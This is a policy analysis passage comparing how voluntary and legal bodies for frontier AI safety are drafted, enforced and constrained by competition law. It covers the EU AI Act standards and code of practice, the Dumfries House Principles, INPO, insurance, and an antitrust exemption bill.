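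Supporters reply that a government agency also has weaknesses. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues that AI companies already have internal safety systems and need independent standard-setting and auditing instead of a regulator under White House control. An agency that the president controls might well relax its rules for a friendly company or punish a critic. This is a reason to protect the regulator from politicians, but a body free of politicians can still depend on the companies it regulates. The Council on Foreign Relations article's plan to separate the money addresses that dependence more directly.

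Smaller developers have a different complaint. The Straits Times reported that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails, but asks who writes them and whose interests they protect. If a full round of tests cost $5 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it on testing, while one with $50 million would spend 10%. Large companies could therefore support strict rules partly because their smaller rivals would struggle to follow them.

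Hassabis answers this by exempting every model below the frontier and offering open-source developers a voice on the board. The exemption should protect most small companies, but not one that catches up with the leaders. The leaders have most reason to fear that kind of competitor, and they would help write the benchmarks used to determine when it has caught up.

Developers of open models also could not fully follow a rule that assumes they still control a model after release. Hassabis wants companies to fix critical vulnerabilities after release, but someone who has already downloaded a model can keep using the old version. Supporters could fairly say that this is a real difference in risk. The rule could reflect that difference and still exclude competitors, which is a good reason to have people outside the three companies decide where the threshold lies.

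The last objection is that a private body gives politicians an excuse not to legislate. The White House reportedly told the three companies to agree among themselves first, which fits this worry. Li quotes someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum as saying that companies and policymakers sometimes set up new organisations to answer public concern without solving the problem. Stan notes that Bill Gates has also said self-regulation is not enough for AI.

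Supporters can point out that legislation was stuck before the companies announced anything, and that a working set of tests would make a law easier to write. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, sees a voluntary commitment between the White House and leading companies as a path to a self-regulatory standard, though he thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. So far, lawmakers have continued to propose bills despite news of the planned authority. Hashim and colleagues report that members of Congress outlined a revised federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, and a new SAFE AI Act in November. Neither has passed, however, and the companies' influence may matter more when a bill comes close to a vote.

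It would be easier to judge the companies' intentions if they said in advance what should happen once their tests work. Hassabis has said that developers should then have to pass the tests before selling in the United States. Nothing reported about the Standards Authority includes a similar commitment, a date for reviewing its progress, or a request for Congress to make its rules binding.

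## What different drafting and voting rules have produced

The views described so far differ on four questions: whether a body's decision rule changes what it writes, whether a voluntary body can punish its members, whether members keep commitments when nobody punishes a breach, and whether the freedom to leave undoes all the rest. Three recent European texts help answer the first, because their drafting processes were very different. National delegations set out to write technical standards for the European Union's AI Act by consensus. Independent experts wrote the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI after a wide consultation. A British charity drafted the Dumfries House Principles in private talks with AI companies and others.

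### Standards for the AI Act

The AI Act describes in general terms the duties of companies that sell "high-risk" AI systems, such as software for sorting job applicants. For example, a system must be accurate enough for its purpose, and a person must be able to oversee it. In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two organisations whose members are national standards bodies, to turn these duties into procedures that an engineer can follow. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the procedures.

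The standards are voluntary, but a draft request from the European Commission explains that, under the Act, a high-risk system that follows them is presumed to meet Articles 9 to 15, as far as the standards cover those articles. These articles deal with matters such as risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. A company that does not use the standards must prove in another way that its system complies.

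According to a presentation from the Council of the EU, JTC 21's participants come from more than 20 countries and include large and small businesses, researchers, consumer groups and other non-profits. Together they "collectively agree" on the content. Staff from the Commission's AI Office attend the working groups and assess whether the drafts satisfy the request. A task group helps organisations that would otherwise struggle to take part.

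The committee missed its original deadline of the end of April 2025. The first of the requested standards, on quality management, reached public enquiry only at the end of October. During public enquiry, the national bodies collect comments on a draft and vote on it.

The technical boards that supervise CEN and CENELEC responded with two sets of measures. On 30 September they stopped JTC 21 from registering new projects unrelated to the Commission's request, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The freeze was to last until the public enquiry on the requested standards was complete, although the boards accepted that some postponed projects met a real demand.

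Two weeks later the boards went much further, with what CEN and CENELEC (2025) called an "exceptional package of measures". Small groups of selected experts would finish the delayed drafts. The package also cut the number of stages, as the law firm CMS noted in *Speed vs Safety* (2025). If the national bodies voted in favour at public enquiry, a standard could go straight to publication without the usual second vote.

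Suppose Arden, the invented developer, sends engineers to JTC 21 through its national standards body. Under the normal procedure, they can object while the working group is drafting, then ask their national body to vote against the text at public enquiry. If the drafters ignore the national body's comments, it can vote against the text again at the end. Under the October measures, a few experts settle the wording of the delayed drafts, and the national body votes only once. A country that votes yes but asks for changes has no later vote if those changes aren't made. Some countries might therefore vote no at the enquiry to keep their influence, which would slow the process down again.

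MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025) reports that several key people involved opposed the departure from consensus. Their objection was serious because the law lets companies rely on these standards partly on the grounds that everyone with an interest had a chance to shape them, and that justification is weaker if a small group settles the difficult passages. CEN and CENELEC replied that the departure was a one-off to get the standards out on time, and that they remained committed to inclusive standards.

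It is harder to say whether the shortcut hurts civil society. A consumer group with one AI specialist can't easily follow a committee for three years, so a faster procedure might help the group more than it helps a company with a standards department. But the group gains little if none of the experts who finish the text share its concerns.

The delay also affected the law itself, because the Commission gave the missing standards as one of its reasons for proposing to postpone the high-risk duties. Companies were supposed to meet these duties from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) records that the EU has postponed these dates to December 2027 and August 2028. A company that preferred to have no rules therefore gained 16 months, or 12 for AI in those products, without anyone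 having to vote against a standard. Nobody had written standards like these before, and the committee had to cover everything from medical devices to hiring software, so the delay does not mean that companies stalled on purpose.

### The EU code of practice

The AI Act sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models. It also set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for a voluntary code of practice that gives these developers detailed guidance on how to comply. The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to chair four working groups and decide the code's wording, rather than asking national delegations to negotiate it.

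About 1,000 participants, including AI developers, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups, could comment on the drafts, but none could vote. The process opened on 30 September 2024. The chairs published drafts in November, December and March, and the final text came out on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after their deadline. They had still produced a long, technical document in a little over nine months.

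The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of the most capable models, those with what the Act calls "systemic risk". The first draft listed six kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; the use of AI to automate AI research; manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, companies had to assess only four. Automated research was no longer a separate item, and discrimination had moved to a list of further risks that companies could consider. Civil society groups protested. The final text keeps the four compulsory risks but partly meets their objections by also requiring companies to search for others, including threats to fundamental rights.

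The safety and security chapter also went from 16 commitments in the third draft to 10 in the final version, though this count is a poor measure of strictness because the chairs merged some commitments.

Several demanding duties survived. Before releasing a model, a developer must have independent outsiders evaluate it, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. If a model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, the developer must send the authorities a first report within two days.

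Arden would see that the outside evaluation resembles the 30-day test. Arden could have blocked it in a body that required unanimity. Here it could only send comments, and the exceptions look like a chair's response to a reasonable objection. Under one exception, a developer does not have to wait indefinitely if no competent tester is available. A developer could abuse this by making little effort to find one, so the Commission will need to check how hard each company looked.

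Gardhouse and colleagues also find that the code covers some risks more thoroughly than the law behind it. The Act contains relatively little about people misusing AI agents, while the code requires extensive precautions against misuse and cyberattack. This is some evidence that independent drafters can add detail that politicians left out. But Gardhouse and colleagues also warn that the Act's reliance on standards and codes leaves companies a lot of discretion, which could weaken the limits on AI agents.

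The chairs couldn't write whatever they liked, because a code that no developer signed would have embarrassed the Commission and been of little practical use, and every developer knew this. Developers also had separate workshops with the chairs, which campaigners criticised as privileged access. A large company therefore had something close to a practical veto over individual passages, but no single company could stop the chairs from publishing.

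In August 2025 the Commission published a list of more than 20 companies that had signed the code. It included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but no Chinese developers. Meta declined to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

Elon Musk's xAI signed the safety and security chapter but not the chapters on transparency and copyright. It could do this because the chairs had written the code in separate parts. If companies had been forced to accept or reject the whole code, a dispute over copyright might have kept a developer of some of the most capable models from signing the safety chapter. xAI had stayed out of the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are its rivals, but it was willing to sign a text that helps companies comply with a law.

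Meta refused to sign the code, but it must still meet the duties under the Act that the code explains. It has to show in some other way that it complies, without the simpler route that signatories have.

### The Dumfries House Principles

On 17 September 2026, King Charles met leaders of the AI industry at Dumfries House, an estate in Scotland. On 4 December, the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private discussions on international affairs, published ten AI principles named after the house. *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes them as guidelines developed with Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others.

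Constantin (2026) reports in *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* that Ditchley wrote the text in confidential talks with the participants. The King told guests that there had been "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement", but Ditchley did not announce how it had settled the disagreements. Unlike the EU code, the text has no public series of drafts, so outsiders cannot tell whether an earlier version was stricter.

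It is not clear that anyone signed the Dumfries House Principles on AI. Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) names Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among those whose people contributed, but it does not list signatories. Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, writes that the five-page text does not list any either. Yet LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, reports that several developers signed on, and LBC's *King warns ‘little time to lose’ to protect humanity from AI threats* uses the word "agreed". The safest reading is that these companies helped with the text and let Ditchley say so. George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's work with governments, said "we welcome" the principles, which is supportive but does not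 commit OpenAI to following them.

Most of the ten headings are hard to disagree with. One of them is that "prudence at the frontier is common sense", and another is that AI should be "safe, honest, and transparent by design". Each comes with practical implications, according to Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026), which relies on a report by Politico, and these are a little more definite:

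- People should be able to appeal to a human being when AI plays a part in the most important decisions about their health, education, security or treatment by the courts.
- Children and vulnerable adults need particular protection from manipulation.
- Developers and the organisations that use their systems should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", as The National quotes the text.
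- Decisions to kill, to convict, or to deny someone care or freedom must stay with a human, according to Faisal.

The duty to keep such decisions with a human is the most specific of these. It would clearly prohibit a health insurer from letting a model refuse treatment without anyone looking at the case. But if an employee approved 200 of the model's refusals an hour, which leaves 18 seconds for each, the insurer could claim that a human made every decision. The duty as reported does not specify whether that is enough. The duty to share responsibility has the same problem, because two companies that accept it can still disagree completely about what is proportionate.

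None of these duties has a number, a deadline or a test. The need to keep companies happy may be part of the reason, but Ditchley also did not set out to write regulation. It says its aim was to describe values and limits that people can use to judge their choices. John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, said it was now up to engineers to turn the principles into practice, which would mean deciding who is accountable at each stage of a system's life and testing the system as it changes. The EU code's drafters did much of that work before anyone signed.

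A voluntary text can become more specific later, as the White House accord did when a government task force set deadlines for its signatories. LaCasse reports that, besides arranging outside evaluation, they are to set up internal safety teams by 31 December, and internal controls and independent review committees by 31 January 2027. He adds that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses a deadline. Nobody has announced a similar timetable for the Dumfries House Principles.

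### Speed, detail and acceptance

| | AI Act standards | EU code of practice | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who settles the text | National delegations by consensus, with small expert groups for delayed drafts since October 2025 | Independent chairs, after comments from about 1,000 participants | Ditchley, after confidential talks |
| Time taken | Requested in May 2023 and due in April 2025; drafts still unfinished 29 months after the request | A little over nine months | 11 weeks |
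| Level of detail | Technical procedures for engineers | Detailed duties, some with deadlines in days | Broad values with some practical implications |
| Acceptance | No signatures; a company accepts a standard by using it | More than 20 companies; xAI in part; Meta refused | Six companies named as contributors; no list of signatories |
| Legal effect | Presumption that a system meets the parts of the Act covered | A recognised way to show compliance with the Act | None |

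Ditchley was the quickest of the three texts to finish and requires the least of companies. It needed the goodwill of several rivals but took only 11 weeks, probably because a company gives up little by agreeing that AI should serve human beings. A text that depends on agreement can therefore be finished quickly, but it tends to be slow when it is also detailed and something valuable depends on the details, as in JTC 21's case.

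The code of practice is the best evidence that the decision rule matters. It is far more detailed than the Dumfries text, and the chairs finished it in about a third of the time JTC 21 had already spent by October 2025. They could move on once they had answered an objection, even if the objector was not satisfied. This rule resembles the IETF's rough consensus, except that the chairs judged for themselves whether they had answered an objection.

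The chairs' method loses some signatures, but it can still prevent more incidents overall. In a rough example, six developers pose equal risks, and a strict code would prevent 60% of serious incidents at a company that follows it, compared with 30% for a lenient code. The lenient code prevents 30% of all incidents if all six sign it, while the strict code prevents 40% if only four do. If the risks are unequal and the two companies that refuse account for more than half of the total, the strict code prevents less than 30%, and the lenient one is better. The calculation also assumes that companies do what they have signed, and the European codes and principles are too recent to tell whether they will.

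### Other explanations for the differences

The three texts differ in much more than how they were written. JTC 21 had to write several standards covering many kinds of product. The code covers one kind of product and a small number of developers, several of which already tested their models for similar dangers. The Dumfries principles give no instructions for any product. The standards would probably have taken longest even under the same decision rule.

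Negotiators also argue harder over texts that carry legal weight. A company that expects to use a standard to defend itself before a regulator will argue over the wording of every requirement. It has less reason to argue over a principle that nobody can enforce, which could explain the speed of the Dumfries talks just as well as anything Ditchley did.

The chairs of the code also had an advantage unrelated to voting, because the Commission could have imposed its own common rules if there had been no adequate code by August 2025. A developer that disliked the draft therefore could not assume that failure would leave it with no rules, and the five-party model suggests that this matters a great deal. But the Commission has a similar power over the standards, where the Act lets it write "common specifications" if the standards bodies do not deliver, and JTC 21 was still late. Perhaps the threat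 was less believable there, since the Commission lacked the staff to write the standards and had asked outside engineers to do it. Either way, the existence of a fallback cannot explain the whole difference between the code and the standards.

A better comparison would be JTC 21 before and after October 2025. Its procedure changed while its subject and legal weight stayed the same, so faster progress afterwards would be stronger evidence of the effect of procedure than any difference between a standard and a royal declaration. The comparison would still be imperfect, because experts had been working on the delayed drafts for about two years and some drafts would have been nearing completion whatever the boards decided.

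### Where companies refuse

A member that can veto a text can weaken or delay it during drafting, so it has no need to refuse it later. Without a veto, an unhappy member has to wait until the text is finished and then decline to sign, so removing vetoes should lead to less obstruction during drafting and more refusals to sign.

Meta's decision fits this prediction well. Meta could not stop the code, so it publicly refused to sign it and had to give a reason. Outsiders can assess that reason and watch how Meta complies with the Act without signing the code. Opposition inside JTC 21 is much harder to see. Outsiders cannot tell from a late standard who delayed it, or whether the cause was obstruction or honest technical difficulty.

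The prediction is only partly right, because some of the resistance came before signing. The chairs removed large-scale discrimination from the compulsory list during drafting, when they still needed developers to sign. They may have decided that it belonged in other laws, since the EU already prohibits many kinds of discrimination. But chairs who want signatures have a reason to make concessions during drafting, and a company that gets the changes it wants in March does not need to refuse to sign in July.

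No company visibly refused the Dumfries House Principles, either during drafting or afterward. The drafting was confidential, and because there was no list of signatories, a company could withhold its support without anyone noticing. A convenor who wants to know which companies object could publish the text with a signature space for each frontier developer and keep the unsigned spaces visible.

The three published drafts of the EU code let anyone see what changed and when, which is more than Ditchley or most voluntary bodies offer. To show whose objection caused a change, the chairs would also have to publish each developer's comments next to the rewritten passages.

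## What sanctions a voluntary body can use and what competition law allows

A voluntary body can't order a developer to keep a promise, so it can only try to make breaking the promise worse for the developer than keeping it. If it does this through an agreement between rival members, they may break competition law.

### The range of sanctions

| Sanction, from weakest to strongest | What it costs the member | AI bodies that can use it |
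|---|---|---|
| Private pressure from other members | Embarrassment and executives' time | Any of them |
| Publishing the breach | Reputation, and perhaps a regulator's attention | Any of them; the Global Network Initiative already publishes a finding on each company |
| Loss of a certificate or listing | Sales to customers who insist on it | C2PA, for tools that record where content came from |
| Loss of shared information | Later warning of attacks | Perhaps the Frontier Model Forum, whose agreement is not public |
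| Contract penalties | Whatever sum the contract sets | None has published such a contract |
| Dearer insurance | Higher premiums, or no cover at all | None |
| Expulsion | Everything that membership is worth | The Global Network Initiative; the Forum has published no expulsion rule |

The order is rough because how much each sanction hurts depends on the member. A company about to sell shares to the public might fear a published finding more than expulsion from a body that few investors know.

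Losing a certificate hurts most when customers' software checks for it. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, maintains a standard for attaching a signed record of origin to an image or video. Software that reads the record checks the signature against C2PA's trust list. The list names the authorities that issue signing certificates, not the products that use them, so C2PA cannot remove a product from it.

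Products that pass C2PA's conformance programme appear on a separate list, but a product can still lose its standing if an authority revokes the certificate it signs with. Nikon revoked its cameras' certificates in 2025 after a user got one model to sign an image it had not captured. C2PA could also drop an authority from the trust list, which would affect every product that relies on that authority. But the conformance programme assesses whether a product signs records properly, so a company would not fail it for leaving most of its AI images unsigned.

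Withholding shared information as a sanction can also harm the public. If the Forum stopped warning Arden, the invented developer, about new jailbreaks, Arden's models would stay open to attacks that its rivals had already blocked.

American courts generally enforce a fixed payment for breach of contract if it is a reasonable estimate of the other side's loss, but not if its purpose is to punish. Google's loss is hard to estimate when Arden lets a tester examine its model for 20 days instead of 30, so a court might not enforce a payment large enough to deter Arden.

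An insurer has its own money at stake, so it may watch a developer more closely than a rival would. It can charge a careless developer more, inspect it, make safety measures a condition of cover, and refuse claims if the developer breaks the terms. But insurance also creates moral hazard, because a developer has less reason to take care once someone else pays for its accidents. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) examines when insurers' oversight reduces risk more than moral hazard increases it. He finds considerable potential for regulation by insurance in frontier AI because developers may not have enough money to pay for a catastrophe, are racing for customers, and tend to have overconfident founders.

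A higher premium may not be enough on its own. Suppose Arden pays $20 million a year for cover, and skipping the 30-day test doubles the premium. Arden pays an extra $20 million but avoids a delay that would cost it $200 million. Refusing to insure Arden would be a much stronger sanction if the law required Arden to have insurance.

Trout does not expect the market to produce this arrangement on its own. He suggests a legal mandate that covers only catastrophic risks and encourages developers to form a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual that they own together. The mandate would bar "pure captives", insurers that a single company sets up to cover itself. He acknowledges that insurers in other industries have sometimes underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which he says did not fund the research.

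### Why quick detection matters

A sanction deters a member only if the member expects someone to notice the breach. A simple model shows how much delay in detection matters. A member that complies earns 3 per round. A member that cheats earns 5 per round until the body catches it, and 1 per round after that. Let *d* be the value the member puts on a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. If *d* is 0.5, 10 in the next round is worth 5 now.

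A member that always complies earns

3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + … = 3/(1 − *d*).

If the body catches a cheat after one round, the cheat earns 5 once and then 1 for ever, which is worth 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Complying is at least as good when

3/(1 − *d*) ≥ 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − *d*) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*d*, so *d* must be at least 0.5. The member complies if it values the next round at least half as much as this one.

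If detection takes two rounds, the cheat earns 5 twice, and cheating is worth 5 + 5*d* + *d*²/(1 − *d*). The same step gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*d*², so *d*² must be at least 0.5 and *d* at least √0.5, or about 0.71. If detection takes four rounds, *d* must be at least about 0.84.

A harsher penalty could make up for slow detection. If detection takes two rounds, the body would have to make the cheat lose 3 in every later round, instead of earning 1, to bring the figure back to 0.5. A voluntary body can't do that, because the member would resign.

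Detection may also be uncertain. If the body has a probability *q* of catching a cheat in each round, *d* must be at least 1/(1 + *q*). That minimum is about 0.67 if the body catches half of all cheats each round, and about 0.91 if it catches a tenth.

In AI, a round might be one model release. A developer that thinks the next model will decide who leads the market puts little weight on later rounds, so a body has to catch any breach quickly. Some breaches, such as a missing safety report, are easy to see, but a test that Arden cut short or ran on an early version of the model could stay hidden for years.

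One proposed remedy is to put evaluators inside the company. In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators with ongoing access like an employee's. They would check that the company followed its safety procedures and report incidents as they happened. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, he compared them to the federal supervisors who work inside large banks, and Anthropic committed to the idea without waiting for its rivals. An embedded evaluator could notice a shortened test within days. This also avoids most of the competition-law problem, since each company can invite evaluators in on its own.

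### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The best-known example of companies policing each other's safety comes from the American nuclear industry. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission urged the industry to set and police its own standards, and by the end of the year the companies that ran American reactors had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

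INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team, which includes people from other companies' plants, spends roughly two weeks watching staff run and maintain the reactor. INPO then grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It keeps the grades from the public but shows them to the industry's chief executives at a yearly meeting, so the head of a badly run plant has to face colleagues who know its grade.

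Those colleagues have good reason to care. Another serious accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them, which is why the political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*. They also have a direct financial reason, because under the Price-Anderson Act, if the damage from an accident exceeds the operator's own liability insurance, every other operator has to pay a share.

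Insurance gives the grades more force. The operators own a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to their plants. It requires them to belong to INPO and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. Federal rules require operators to carry property insurance, so a company that left INPO could struggle to keep running its reactors.

INPO's sanctions are backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can shut them down. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting enough change. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO's peer pressure worked only after that, when it wrote to the owner's directors condemning the company's management and the top executives soon left.

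INPO and the NRC both inspected the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, but neither caught in time that acid was eating through the steel lid of the reactor. When workers found the damage in 2002, the acid had gone almost all the way through. American reactors have far fewer unplanned shutdowns than they did in 1980, but the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement is due to INPO.

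| What the nuclear industry has | What frontier AI has in the United States |
|---|---|
| Regular inspections by an industry body | No equivalent; outside testers work by invitation, and Anthropic has promised to embed evaluators |
| Grades for each plant, shown to all chief executives | None; the Frontier Model Forum's framework grades jailbreaks, not companies |
| A mutual insurer that requires membership and uses the grades | None |
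| Shared liability for one operator's accident | None in law, though a disaster would damage every developer's reputation |
| A federal regulator that licenses plants and can shut them | No licensing agency; the government has intervened case by case |

The last gap is the most important. The American government has acted against particular models, and Just Security reports that in one case it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for 18 days. A developer cannot plan around this kind of intervention, and a voluntary body cannot easily use it as a threat. The NRC, by contrast, has permanent inspectors and published rules, and nuclear operators know roughly what will bring a shutdown.

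Anthropic has drafted a federal bill, described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Outside evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would review each large developer and report any imminent serious risk within 72 hours. The department could ask a federal judge to halt a model, but only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The draft would override some state laws, and it is one of several competing proposals.

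The industries also differ in how much their members compete. In 1979 most reactor owners were regulated utilities with local monopolies, so one company gained little when another had to close a plant for repairs. Frontier developers sell to the same customers. If they agreed to make Arden wait, they would gain some of its business, which raises a competition law issue.

### When cooperation breaks the Sherman Act

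Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. According to Holland & Knight, courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or simply to produce less, as illegal "per se", whatever the companies' reasons. Courts judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm to it.

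Safety does not fit easily into either approach. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had stopped its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous. Developers that agreed to release models more slowly because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument. Just Security notes that public safety justifications do badly even under the rule of reason.

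If six developers promise each other to hold every new model for 30 days, a court could treat that as an agreement to limit output. They face much less legal risk if they pay for a shared set of tests and each decides for itself how long to wait. But this second arrangement is weaker, because Arden can decide not to wait.

Competitors who jointly expel a rival from a voluntary body may be organising a boycott. In the leading case, *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), a buying cooperative of office supply shops had expelled a member. The Supreme Court held that such an expulsion is automatically illegal only if the group has market power or controls something a business needs to compete.

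Expulsion from a voluntary AI body deters Arden only if membership is valuable, but the more Arden needs membership to compete, the more likely its expulsion is to be illegal. Excluding Arden from a discussion forum would do it little harm and carry little legal risk for the body. Withdrawing a certificate that every large customer demanded would be a powerful sanction, but Arden would have a much stronger legal case if its rivals made that decision. Written rules, evidence and an independent appeal would help the body defend itself. FINRA faces less legal risk when it expels a broker, because it acts under a federal statute and an agency reviews its decisions.

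### What existing laws protect

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason. If the partners notify the government, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses instead of the usual three times that amount. But Just Security argues that the notification process seldom suits AI security work, because an engineer who has just found a flaw needs to call a rival's engineer that day and has no formal venture to register. The Act also excludes many agreements about how the partners sell their products, so it would offer little protection for an agreement to delay a release.

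Congress extended similar protection to standards bodies in 2004. To qualify, a body must write voluntary consensus standards openly, balance the interests involved, and offer due process and appeals. An ISO-style committee fits this description much better than a consortium of six developers. The protection covers the body but not the companies that take part, so rivals that used a standard to shut Arden out could still face triple damages.

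The closest precedent for sharing threat information is in cybersecurity. Companies' lawyers had been warning them not to exchange details of attacks with competitors. In April 2014 the Department of Justice (DOJ) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the two agencies that enforce federal competition law, issued a joint statement that antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing. An article on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, explains that the statement dealt with technical details such as the signatures of known attacks. The statement did not offer similar assurance about sharing prices, customer information or business plans.

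An agency statement does not bind private plaintiffs or state governments, though a court may find it persuasive. Congress therefore passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act in December 2015, 20 months after the statement, and exempted the sharing of cybersecurity information from antitrust law. The Act would probably cover a stolen password list, but according to Just Security it does not cover current AI risks.

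Companies also have less general guidance than they used to. In late 2024 the agencies withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and they have since asked for comments on a replacement. A company can ask the DOJ to review a planned arrangement or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion, but the answer often takes months.

### The legal risk of four kinds of cooperation

The ratings below are rough judgements, and the details of a particular agreement could change any of them.

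| Activity | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing threats | Low | The 2014 statement supports it, if companies stick to technical details |
| Setting test standards | Low to moderate | Usually lawful, but riskier if the standard keeps a rival out |
| Expelling a member | Moderate, or high if membership is essential | May be a boycott |
| Pacing development | High | Resembles an agreement to limit output |

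Companies may feel exposed even when the legal risk is low. When asked in April 2026 about the joint effort by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic against model copying, the acting head of the DOJ's antitrust division declined to discuss it but told Semafor that his team monitored such activity in AI (*DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026). A cautious company lawyer could easily take that as a reason to advise against taking part.

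Test standards carry more risk under competition law when developers must meet them to sell. *The “Safety” Cartel*, in the newsletter aicentral, points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a rival's model passes it. If the developers in a body set the pass mark just below their own scores and just above Arden's, Arden could fairly question whether they chose it for safety.

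Amodei's proposal shows how easily a standard can turn into pacing. He suggests that a model with a certain dangerous ability should have to meet agreed safety conditions before its developer can deploy it or develop it further, so this test standard would also impose a delay. He also suggests limits on the computing power used for training, which would restrict production more directly. Holland & Knight quote him as accepting that some of this coordination is "legally challenging, and will require government support".

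### What American enforcers said in autumn 2026

The officials who responded to Amodei's essay were mostly unsympathetic to a new antitrust exemption. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said on 15 September, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." He thought the companies were asking for protection from competitors.

Stanley Woodward, who oversees antitrust at the DOJ, was more open. Two days later he said the administration was considering whether to update the cybersecurity guidance to cover AI threats, according to *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*, a Bloomberg report published in Spanish by Perfil. He said any frontier laboratory that wanted to raise a concern would get a meeting, but none had asked for one. By 7 October, however, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a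 coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026).

Two former enforcers also saw no need for an exemption. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the DOJ's antitrust division, argued that the law does not prohibit legitimate work on safety and security. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, said existing laws already deal with dangerous products. Kanter's argument is persuasive for sharing jailbreaks, but it does not settle whether rivals may agree on a delay, which is what the companies were asking for.

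Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One noted that industries have often used safety as cover for standards that harm competition. Another feared that technology would soon make rules written by Congress obsolete, whereas an agency could amend its guidance. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the experts and published their answers without names, so the answers are better evidence of the range of arguments than of how common each view is among experts.

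### The exemption bill

U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* on 23 July 2026, before Amodei's essay. The bill would exempt two kinds of cooperation from competition law. Companies could share information or help each other with serious AI security risks listed in the bill, including theft by hostile countries, help with weapons, and loss of human control. They could also agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI to reduce those risks, if they first told the DOJ in writing which risk they were addressing and what they planned to restrict.

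The second part would make the 30-day test much safer legally. The developers would need to notify the DOJ but would not need its approval. If someone sued, the developers would have to prove they had acted in good faith and that any other purpose was insubstantial. That could be difficult for companies that expected the delay to protect their profits as well as the public. The attorney general could also ask a court to stop a delay that was likely to increase the overall risk, for example by letting a more dangerous developer catch up.

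The bill would do less to help a body punish Arden. The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) presents a ban on boycotts as one of the bill's guardrails, but the bill's text expressly excludes boycotts only where it covers sharing information and assistance. Companies that had agreed on a delay might argue that the exemption also covered penalizing a member that broke the agreement, but nothing in the bill clearly allows this. Outsiders might never learn about the agreement, because the notices to the DOJ would be exempt from disclosure.

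Supporters of the bill include Google, several AI safety groups and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The Just Security article, whose writers helped develop the proposal, also supports it and argues that guidance alone would leave companies exposed to private lawsuits. Some lawmakers and smaller technology companies worry that a waiver would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

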